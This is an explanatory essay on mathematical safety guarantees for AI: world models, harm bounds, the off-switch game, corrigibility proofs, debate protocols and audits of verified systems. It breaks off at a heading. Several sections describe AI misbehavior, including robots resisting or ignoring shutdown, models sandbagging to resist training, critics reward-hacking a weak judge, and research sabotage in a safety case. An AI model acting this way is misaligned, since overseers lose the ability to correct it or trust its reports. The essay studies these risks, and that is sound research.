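They consider a verifier at level 8 or above necessary for a strong guarantee. For formal proofs, level 9 is enough, because people can inspect the program that checks the proof, which can be only a few hundred lines long, instead of the proof itself.

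A high level on one scale does not make up for a low level on another. A level 9 verifier used with a black-box simulator would prove only that the AI is safe in the simulator. On these scales, a certified image classifier combines a level 9 verifier with a handwritten specification for one narrow property and no world model. Its certificate therefore covers the label but not what happens when someone acts on that label.

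### Can a world model be accurate enough?

For a guarantee to hold in reality, the world model must allow for whatever actually happens, or the chance that it fails to do so must be small and known. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case. Suppose a verifier proves that an AI is safe for n steps, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. The AI is then safe in reality with a probability of at least:

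> (1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a thousand, this falls to 37% after 1,000 steps. A system that acts once a second takes a million steps in less than twelve days, and keeping the figure at 99% for that long requires an ε of about one in 100 million. Establishing that error rate by observation alone, at 95% confidence, would require watching about 300 million steps without an error, which would take more than nine years.

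The limit on ε must also hold for the actions the AI chooses. An AI that searches thousands of plans for one that looks good in the model will tend to find plans that would turn out worse than the model predicts. An error rate measured on ordinary behavior could therefore be far too low for these plans, much as a failure rate measured on old jailbreak suffixes is a poor guide to the failure rate on new ones.

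Engineers have written adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers and other systems whose surroundings they know well. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that AI will have to learn or write much of the model for the economy or an ecosystem. To model people, they suggest specifying a set of possible behaviors and proving safety for every one of them. A broader set is more likely to include what people really do, but the verifier can then approve fewer actions. For example, no car can be proved safe if the set allows other drivers to do anything at all.

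Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) are more confident, writing in *Provably safe systems* that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely and define exact limits on what an AI may do. Under their proposal, even an AI that nobody understands would have to supply a proof that each action it recommends is safe. They call this approach the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better.

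Doubts about such proofs predate both proposals. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's warning that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are accurate in the conditions where today's AI operates, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those conditions.

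In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Dickson (2024) raises the more practical objection that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete sets of symbolic rules for a prover to work with. Even if they did, collecting accurate enough data about the starting conditions would be very hard. Dickson adds that engineers have known about such limits for decades and finds it puzzling that leading advocates of verification have mostly dismissed them.

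Omohundro accepted most of Dickson's specific points, including that the limited use of formal methods is some evidence of serious obstacles. But Omohundro expects much more powerful adversaries over the next decade, along with AI that is much better at mathematics, so past experience may be a poor guide. Better mathematics would help with finding proofs and perhaps with discovering scientific rules, but not with measuring the state of a patient's cells.

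Another reply to Dickson described how engineers verify computer chips. They often prove small parts correct but still run randomized tests on the larger design. In 2023, one team proved a circuit for double-precision division correct in 7.5 hours by splitting the problem into pieces. This example supports both sides, since engineers can design a system to be easier to verify, but they don't rely on proof alone even in a field with exact specifications.

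The knowledge these proposals require is hardest to get in biology. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares what some of them require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues partly concede this, noting that a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that have to come from data.

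One broader reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model is that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans, which requires accurate world models to be possible. But such models might not be enough for a safety proof. An AI can do great damage if it finds one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything that might go wrong. The AI's own model could also be in a form that no verifier can use.

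They also reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and it is an advantage over a test whose assumptions nobody has written down. But a real-world test can expose a problem that nobody thought to include in a model.

### Bounding harm when the true model is unknown

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) proposes an oracle that assigns probabilities to many theories of how the world works, rather than choosing one world model, and updates them as data arrive. For any proposed action, the oracle searches for the highest chance of harm under any theory that is still plausible.

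The proof uses a fact about this kind of updating. Suppose the true theory starts with probability P. Unlucky data may lower that probability for a while, but the chance that it ever falls below δ × P is at most δ. The oracle keeps every theory whose current probability is at least α, where α is smaller than δ × P. So, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it never discards the true theory, and at every step:

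> true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm under any theory the oracle keeps

If the true theory has a prior probability of one in a thousand and δ is 1%, α must be below one in 100,000. The oracle must then include some very unlikely theories in its calculation. If one of them gives an action a 30% chance of harm, the bound for that action cannot be lower than 30%, even if the theory is false. The oracle might therefore block many harmless actions.

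The bound has several premises:

- The true theory is among those the oracle considers, and its starting probability is above zero.
- Whoever sets α knows a lower limit on that starting probability, without knowing which theory is true.
- The oracle calculates the probabilities correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues note that exact calculation is usually infeasible, although approximations can improve with more computing power.
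- The theories share a definition of harm that matches what people mean by it.

It is hard to see how anyone could establish that the list includes the true theory. The proof as stated requires the true theory rather than a good approximation, because even a slightly wrong theory can lose nearly all its probability as data accumulate. A longer list is more likely to contain the true theory, but the starting probabilities must still sum to one, so each theory tends to get a smaller share. α must then be smaller, so the oracle keeps more theories and becomes more cautious.

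### Which outcomes count as safe?

The bound also does not define harm. Engineers routinely write specifications for narrower systems, such as a robot that must not collide with anything. It is much harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could instead require that the AI never give advice it believes to be harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to identify the AI's beliefs.

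Developers could also use a substitute for harm that is easier to measure. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a substitute may match people's judgment in normal situations but stop matching it once a capable AI optimizes for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Learning the specification from human choices is also difficult, because several sets of preferences usually fit the same choices, even with unlimited data.

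Some proposals for provably safe AI suggest ways to make specifications easier to write. A specification for a whole system can be simpler than one for its parts. For example, engineers can require a self-driving car to avoid collisions without defining what it means to recognize a pedestrian correctly. They can also require more than safety strictly needs, for example that an AI have no incentive to influence the outside world. Some researchers have tried to prove that an AI would have no incentive to resist being shut down.

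The most credible specifications are narrow. Drawing on Tegmark and Omohundro's work, Dalrymple and colleagues list computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in a certain place or for a limited time, and DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens. The last is far less demanding than their other DNA example, because a machine can compare an order with a list of forbidden sequences without any model of disease. But a proof that it does so would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

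### Cheaper proofs

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged that strong guarantees of even simple software properties took a great deal of specialist labor. They predicted that AI could take over much of this work, and it has begun to do so. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's Claude model proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

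AI has also produced machine-checked proofs in mathematics, many in Lean. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, explains what such code does and does not establish. The first check is whether the formal statement matches the intended one.

The post gives the example of a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero. The formal statement is therefore false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, yet Lean accepts it as well-formed. Of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a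 corollary, so Lean has not checked the main result.

Checking a statement can also take a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The definitions behind its statement take up about 5,600 lines, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

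That reasoning works in mathematics because a badly stated theorem is often false, and a false statement can't be proved in Lean. It works much less well for safety, because a specification that omits some kind of harm is easier to satisfy than a correct one. A successful proof is therefore little evidence that the specification is complete.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification services, so this conclusion suits their business, but the Lean examples support it.

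Progress on ordinary software and mathematics also doesn't mean that anyone can verify a large neural network. In the 2026 competition, the best verifier still ran out of time on some small image classifiers. Tegmark proposes turning what a network has learned into ordinary code and verifying the code instead. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example, a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted its method as a Python program, and the researchers proved the method correct for all numbers, not only those in the training data. The proof covers only the extracted program, so a developer would have to run that program or prove that the network always gives the same answers.

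Extending the method to large models would require a detailed account of how they work, and two leading research teams have moved away from seeking one. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has turned from fully explaining neural networks to research that could help safety work within 18 months. The reasons include a growing need to investigate misaligned behavior and a concern that models' written reasoning will reveal less of their thinking. Lindsey also writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier.

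Cammarata is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Even if this is right, knowing what most neurons respond to is far from having an exact description that a verifier could use.

A gatekeeper does not need such a description because it checks the AI's outputs. But its verifier must be able to reason about those outputs, which is much easier for a computer program or a plan for a power grid than for a page of advice.

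### A change of course in Britain

ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, has put the framework into practice in a program called Safeguarded AI, initially led by Dalrymple. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

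By May 2026 the plan had changed. In the program's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann explains that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA canceled a part of the program devoted to machine learning and moved its £18 million to open-source tools for modeling and proof. The first applications are now in cybersecurity, and the program is due to end in late 2027.

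These reasons concern timing and politics, so the change is not evidence that the framework failed technically. ARIA (2025) also says it chose cybersecurity because an earlier American military program, HACMS, had shown that verified software can be made meaningfully secure. Ammann notes that components from that work withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Still, specifications and world models are easiest to write for software. ARIA hopes to extend the program to energy, transport and medical devices later. For complex scientific models, such as climate models, Ammann suggests that the goal may have to shift from proving a model correct to proving it consistent.

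The change also affects an assumption about adoption. A guarantee protects people only from the AI systems it covers, and *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that developers who used only verified tools could not compete with those who built generally capable AI. To solve this, Tegmark would ban AGI that lacks quantitative safety bounds. ARIA's judgment about gatekeepers suggests that governments are unlikely to agree on such a ban soon.

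### How far does the comparison with classifiers go?

Each of the five classes of assumption behind a certified classifier has a counterpart here.

| Assumption about | Certified classifier | Guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| The property | A stable label is the right label | The specification rules out every unacceptable outcome |
| The attacker | Changes stay within the certified radius | The world model covers what people, nature and the AI might do |
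| The computation | The program behaves like the function in the proof | The same, for every sensor and machine involved |
| The tool | The verifier has no relevant bugs | The same |
| The origin | Nobody tampered with the data or weights | Nobody biased the world model or specification |

Proposals for provably safe AI make almost the same assumptions about the computation and the tool as provable defenses do. Dalrymple and colleagues mention attackers who got into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware, and Xena notes that Lean has had a bug that made it unsound. Small proof checkers and better hardware can reduce these risks.

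The assumption about origin changes more. A gatekeeper that checks every output depends less on who trained the AI. But if another AI writes the world model or the specification, an error or hidden bias there could let harmful actions pass. Ammann acknowledges part of this problem. The thesis assumes that AI can speed up the work without people having to trust it blindly, but Ammann adds that how much it helps depends on how reliable and aligned it is.

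The comparison is weakest when it comes to the attacker. Researchers certified small pixel changes largely because the mathematics was manageable, even though real attackers had little reason to stay within that limit. The failures of those certificates are therefore weak evidence about a world model that experts build for a particular machine and check against observations. The helicopter is a better comparison for such a model, and its verified software held up.

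A safety system can also refuse to act, while an ordinary classifier has to label every input. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend watching for signs that the world model is wrong and switching to a trustworthy backup if they appear. This helps only if the signs appear before the harm. The backup needs its own guarantee, since a self-driving car cannot safely turn itself off on a highway.

In another respect, the classifier results may be too reassuring. A classifier doesn't choose its inputs, so someone else has to find the ones on which it fails. A capable AI that plans its own actions could find gaps in the world model or the specification without an outside attacker, and without intending to, because the plans that exploit them score well.

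## What do proofs about shutdown and debate assume?

Some proofs concern what an AI has reason to do. If an AI gains nothing by resisting shutdown or deceiving its supervisors, people may not have to foresee every harmful plan it could find. Researchers have proved such results about shutdown and about debate, in which two AIs argue before a weaker judge.

### The off-switch game

A machine with a goal usually has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that this reason can disappear if the machine's goal is to give a person what they want and it is unsure what that is. In the paper's model, a robot considers an action whose value to the person is U. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and let the person decide. The person knows U and,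 being rational, allows the action only if U is positive.

> best the robot can do alone = max(E[U], 0)
> value of letting the person decide = E[max(U, 0)]

E stands for the average over everything the robot considers possible. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. Letting the person decide is therefore never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

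Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. A perfect human would allow the good action and block the bad one, so deferring is worth 6. If the human errs with probability e, deferring is worth:

> 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

When e exceeds 0.4, this is less than 2, so the robot does better by ignoring the human. If the robot is more confident, it takes fewer human mistakes to reach that point.

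| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Human error rate above which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that robots should sometimes ignore people. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. They also show that designers can't solve the problem by making a robot less certain than the evidence warrants, because the robot then chooses worse actions. The loss grows with the number of actions available.

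Their results for fallible humans assume that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that human errors follow a particular formula. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of errors. The game still covers only one decision, and the robot can learn about U only from the person's choice. If the robot had another way to learn about U, it might do better to disable the switch, learn about U that way, and then decide for itself.

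### A robot with the wrong beliefs

The proof uses the robot's own beliefs about what the person wants, so it assumes those beliefs are sound. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples in which they are not. In one, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the person wants. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, and the robot values the risky action at 2 or 54 instead. Both numbers are greater than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person says.

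The loss of 50 occurs in 5% of cases and takes 2.5 off the average result. The person can't gain more than 2 in any other case, so the average is negative whatever orders they give. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot sees no reason to obey it. Carey then considers three repairs:

- **Hard-code the robot to obey the switch.** This raises the average to 0.9, unless the robot can avoid the situations in which the person could use the switch.
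- **Give the robot a large reward for shutting down.** It then shuts down even when it is working properly, so it achieves nothing.
- **Pay it for shutting down exactly what it would expect to earn by continuing.** This works if avoiding the switch costs the robot a little. It fails if avoiding the switch brings a small benefit, for example because the robot can use the switch's parts for something else.

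None of this contradicts the theorem, which requires correct beliefs. But people need an off switch mainly when something has gone wrong, and here the error that makes the robot dangerous also makes it disobey shutdown commands. Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. The robot must also have no incentive to remove the module, and none of the three repairs reliably ensures this.

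### Provable corrigibility

Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes to make obedience a goal in itself instead of deriving it from uncertainty. The agent receives five separate scores, for waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding side effects and doing its task. Their weights, α₁ to α₅, decrease in that order. If B is the largest possible size of the task score, one condition on the weights is:

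> 2α₁ > 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅

The left side is what the agent loses by acting without approval instead of waiting. The right side is the most it could gain from acting without approval in its scores for truth, side effects and the task. An agent that maximizes the total will therefore always wait, and Nayebi proves that it will also be truthful and leave the switch alone. This holds no matter how irrational the human is, unlike in the off-switch game.

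An agent can be corrigible and still do more harm than good if the human approves bad actions. To show that people benefit, Nayebi assumes a vigilant human, who stops the agent whenever its action would be worse on average than shutting down.

A real agent would have to learn the five scores from data. Nayebi shows that the chance of a violation in a single decision is at most a constant times the combined error in the agent's planning and its learned scores. The paper's abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error in any possible situation. Good average results on test data don't establish such a limit.

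The conditions of the many-round theorem are very hard to meet. Its discount factor γ is the value the agent places on a reward one round from now compared with the same reward today. Each of three safety margins must be larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, with the last weight multiplied by B. One margin is always smaller than α₄ and the sum is always larger than 4α₄, so γ must be below 1/9, which means the agent cares almost nothing about the future. The bound on violations also grows quickly, and when γ is 0.1, the formula multiplies the error by more than a billion after ten rounds. The result for a single decision is much more solid than the result for long tasks, where shutdown matters most.

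Nayebi also assumes that any new agent the system creates inherits the same five scores. If an attacker has altered the agent, no program can decide in every case whether the agent will ever misbehave. The proof uses an agent that misbehaves only if another program eventually stops running. A perfect test for misbehavior would then reveal whether any given program stops, which is known to be impossible. This rules out a universal test but not a proof about a particular agent designed to be easy to verify. Nayebi doubts that developers would restrict themselves to such agents and instead shows that checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

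### Debate

A vigilant human has to recognize a bad action, which may be impossible if the AI's work is too complicated to follow. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate for such cases in 2018. One AI gives an answer, another tries to find flaws in it, and a judge rewards the winner. Debate is meant to work because a lie should be easier to expose than to defend. In a dispute about a large piece of software, for instance, the two AIs might narrow their disagreement until the judge only has to check which version of a library is in use.

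The first theorems about debate assumed that both AIs had unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved that an honest debater can win with little more computation than it takes to solve the problem. In the simplest version, the first AI writes out all its reasoning and the second points to one step. The judge checks only that step, so the judge has little work to do even if the argument has a million steps.

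People often disagree, so another version has the first AI predict what share of them would accept each step. If the second AI objects, the judge compares the prediction with real people's answers. The proof assumes a limit, K, on how strongly small changes in people's answers can affect the conclusion. The number of human judgments needed grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. Even when K is 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million judgments to settle one disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have checked a version of this theorem in Lean, with different constants.

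The machine-checked proof does not cover whether the theorem's premises hold in practice. People must be able to check the whole argument given enough time, and the AIs must be able to predict human judgments accurately. Those judgments must also be right, because the theorem treats them as the standard of truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem the case where judges answer some questions wrongly.

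Writing out every step takes a lot of work, so other versions of debate split a claim into parts and examine only one of them. This allows obfuscated arguments, in which both AIs know that there is a mistake somewhere but neither can find it. Suppose a dishonest AI claims that a very large number is prime. It divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Its opponent can use a fast test to show that the number is not prime, but finding a factor could take any computer too long. The opponent therefore can't identify a range that contains a factor, so the debate doesn't refute the false claim.

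### The stability assumption

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the second AI's task from finding the mistake to estimating the probability that each part of the argument is true. The first AI must then pick a part and say whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that part, and people judge the last part. Suppose an argument has ten parts, one of them false, and neither AI knows which. The second AI can give each part a 10% chance of being false. The first AI then can't point to a probability that is badly wrong, so lying brings it almost no reward.

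An honest AI can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. More exactly, for some number ρ:

> if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε

Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the claim that most studies of a drug find that it works. If two-thirds of the studies do, the claim has a ρ of 4 by their calculation, however many studies there are. An argument that needs all ten of its steps to be correct has a ρ of 10, because a 5% doubt about each step can become a 50% doubt about the conclusion. Long mathematical proofs are therefore poorly suited to debate, and the researchers suggest checking them in Lean instead.

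If an argument is unstable, an honest AI may lose even though it is right. The protocol is then less useful, but the proof that an AI gains nothing by lying still holds. That proof also limits each claim to a few parts, because the second AI's computation includes a factor of 2³𐞥, where q is the number of parts. The factor is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the coauthors found and corrected the error, and the current version dates from July 2026. A safety argument that relied on the earlier version would have had a mathematical flaw in addition to any flaws in its assumptions.

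### What must hold besides the theorem

These theorems show which strategies would earn the most reward, but not that a trained AI will adopt them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else a developer would have to establish. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. This one concerns an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The AI works in an isolated data center for perhaps 12 hours at a time and returns a research paper, after which the developers reset the data center.

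| Claim | Main support | Gap or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the AI to debate about as well as it can | A proof that good strategies are within its reach, and signs that training has leveled off | Nobody knows how to make sure that the AI isn't holding back |
| An AI that debates well gives mostly correct answers | A theorem about the debate protocol | Human judges may make systematic errors, and there is no evidence yet that real arguments are stable |
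| The AI stays honest in use | Training continues during use | This is too slow where a few errors could do great harm |
| A small share of errors can't cause a disaster | Isolation and regular resets | The remaining errors could be coordinated |

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can currently make a strong safety argument this way. They expect good human judgments to be among the hardest parts to secure, and they see a major gap in the lack of any guarantee that the AI won't hold back. Random mistakes by judges should cancel out during training, but the AI would learn to exploit systematic ones.

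### Testing the premises

Several recent experiments test whether judges are good enough. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology before and after reading a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When only one AI argued for an answer, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Groups that combined their answers by weighted voting did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

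These are real gains, but guessing would have given 50% accuracy. A judge who is wrong 42% of the time would be too unreliable for the robot in the earlier example to obey. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 1.0).

Debate raised the accuracy of one AI judge, GPT-5.2, from 84.9% to 90.4%. The accuracy of another, Claude Sonnet 4, fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the fall could be due to chance. These results matter because the safety case uses AI judges that imitate people for most of the training.

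*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) studies the kind of systematic error that worries Buhl and colleagues. In 196 judgments of debates where one side appealed to a cognitive bias, people chose that side 62% of the time. They tended to be more accurate when they relied on physical evidence, but the sample was small.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker AI judge recognize correct answers to coding and logic problems. The critic helped in three of five pairs of models, mostly by making the judge less likely to accept wrong answers. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. In the other two pairs, neither condition held and the critic made no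 difference. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but developers could measure both conditions before they rely on debate.

Some evidence also suggests that honesty has an advantage in debate. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models were most persuasive when they defended what they believed. But their arguments for the opposite side could be better and more elaborate, so a judge who rewards polish might favor the wrong side.

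The most direct test of training comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers.

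This success depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead models to exploit the judge unless developers add such restrictions. They also report that Wells and colleagues found that debate training improved accuracy but taught the critic to win with false objections.

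### When the trained system can exploit the assumption

The critic in the DeepMind experiment learned to exploit the judge by writing long objections, because these earned more reward. No outside attacker taught it to do this. A more capable model, or one trained for longer, is likely to find more such weaknesses.

A false assumption can also create the motive to exploit it. In Carey's example, the sign error gives the robot both a harmful goal and a reason to ignore the off switch, whereas an error in an image classifier's certificate doesn't make anyone want to attack the classifier. Because the sign error causes both failures, a developer can't multiply their probabilities as if they were independent.

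An AI system may also influence the evidence about itself. Training can only reward behavior that the AI tries, so an AI that avoids some strategies may appear to have finished learning. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that models deliberately trained to hold back could resist later training in this way, and that some leading models reason about doing so when they know enough about their situation. The experiments do not show that any model has done this on its own initiative.

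Developers have advantages over a trained system that they lack against an outside attacker. They can choose what it sees, run the same test thousands of times from the same starting point, and retrain it when they find a problem. The system may also have no goal of causing harm, and researchers disagree about how likely such a goal is to arise.

Training can sometimes remove unwanted behavior too. Kenton and colleagues prompted some models to behave badly and found that debate training overrode the instruction. Jang and colleagues' models resisted training because they had learned to avoid the behavior it would have rewarded. Training can probably override a prompted instruction more easily than a learned habit, so Kenton and colleagues' result is only weak evidence about an AI that has a reason to hold back.

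Buhl and colleagues respond by assuming that the AI will make its remaining errors wherever they would do the most harm, and they rely on isolation and resets to keep the total harm small. These protections are easier to trust than the judge because the AI's rewards don't depend on them and engineers can test them separately. However, they work only where a few mistakes are tolerable, and Buhl and colleagues also assume that the AI is not extremely superhuman.

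## How could the assumptions behind a guarantee be audited?

Auditing a guarantee means looking for evidence that one of its assumptions is false for the deployed system. Researchers in privacy, distributed computing and network security have audited systems with published proofs, and most of the faults they found were outside the part the proof covered.

### Privacy proofs

Differential privacy is a proved limit on how much a program's output can reveal about any one person in its data. For a trained model, it limits how well anyone can tell whether the training data included a particular example. The limit depends on a number called epsilon (ε), and a smaller ε means more privacy. Suppose an attacker examines a model and guesses whether its training data included a certain image. Apart from a tiny correction, the guarantee requires that:

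> rate of correct "yes" guesses ÷ rate of false "yes" guesses < e^ε

An audit uses this inequality in reverse. If an attack achieves a higher ratio than e^ε, the claimed ε must be wrong.

In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited an open-source program for training digit classifiers. Its inventors had reported 98.9% accuracy on MNIST with an ε of 0.21, a 30-fold improvement on the best earlier work. The auditors trained 100,000 models on MNIST and another 100,000 on MNIST plus one mislabeled image. They then used each model's error on that image to guess whether the model had been trained on it.

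The auditors guessed that the image was in the training data for 4.922% of the models that had trained on it and 0.174% of those that had not, a ratio of about 28. The claimed ε of 0.21 allows a ratio of only 1.23. Even after a very cautious allowance for chance, the true ε had to be above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value. About 1,000 models, or eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence.

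The cause was a bug. A differentially private program adds noise in proportion to the most that one example can change a training step. The code divided this maximum by the number of examples in each batch, 4,096, although an earlier step had already allowed for the batch size. The noise was therefore 4,096 times too small. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar mistakes in other programs, and they suggest a simple check:

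> size of the whole batch's gradient ≤ 4,096 × claimed maximum for one example

The faulty program violated this rule, so its developers could have caught the bug during an ordinary training run. With the right amount of noise, the program passed the check, but its models became much less accurate.

This audit could refute the guarantee but not confirm it, because the guarantee covers all images, and another image might have revealed something even if the chosen one had not.

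Complicated programs are harder to audit this way. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, explain that a program with many steps can have so many possible outputs that an auditor would need an impractical number of runs. Even a successful attack would not reveal which step was at fault. Their tool instead checks the steps inside the program. It runs the program on two datasets that differ in one person's record, using the same random numbers and replaying the same noisy results. If a later step that is supposed to use only those noisy results behaves differently in the two runs, private data has leaked into it.

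The tool also compares the inputs to each noise-adding step. If a program declares that one person can change a total by at most 1, but the total changes by 5 between the two runs, the declaration is false and the developer knows which line to fix. Cebere and colleagues audited 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations. They write that most privacy bugs come from how developers connect the standard components, not from the components themselves. But the tool needs access to the code, and it can miss a fault that the chosen pair of datasets doesn't trigger.

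### Verified software

A similar pattern appeared in distributed systems, in which several computers keep copies of the same data and must agree despite crashes and lost messages. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) searched three systems with machine-checked proofs (IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar) for more than eight months and found 16 bugs.

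| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocols | 0 | – |
| Code that connects them to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old backup before it had saved the new one |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool accepted any program if the prover crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | A specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |

Many of the bugs came from false assumptions about the software's environment. For example, Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated by a method that can lose or repeat messages. A single lost message could stop users from ever seeing an update.

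IronFleet's verification tool stopped reading the verifier's report before the line about a crash, so it treated the crash as a success. IronFleet's download also contained incompatible files that prevented the prover from starting. A developer could therefore have received a message that a program was correct when nothing had checked it.

Verification seemed to work where developers applied it. Fonseca and colleagues found 12 protocol bugs reported in one year across four widely used unverified systems. They warn against comparing the totals directly, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. The verified systems were also research prototypes. But IronFleet, which had the least unverified code of the three verified systems, had no bugs in its connecting code.

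Fonseca and colleagues turned their experience into a set of tests that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Three of its methods could be useful elsewhere:

- **Give the verifier something it must reject.** This exposes a tool that accepts everything. SoundnessBench does the same for neural networks, with counterexamples planted in advance.
- **Break the system on purpose and repeat the proof.** If the broken version still passes, the specification has a gap. In IronFleet, the researchers changed seven lines to turn off the protection against repeated requests, and the program still passed.
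- **Test the connecting code by itself.** One program repeats and reorders messages, interrupts disk writes and produces false errors, all of which real machines can do.

IronFleet's developers did not accept the gap in the specification as a bug, because they understood the property they had promised to allow repeated requests. They responded by adding a comment to the code. The audit was still useful, because a user could easily have assumed a stronger property that does not allow repeated requests.

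### A Wi-Fi handshake

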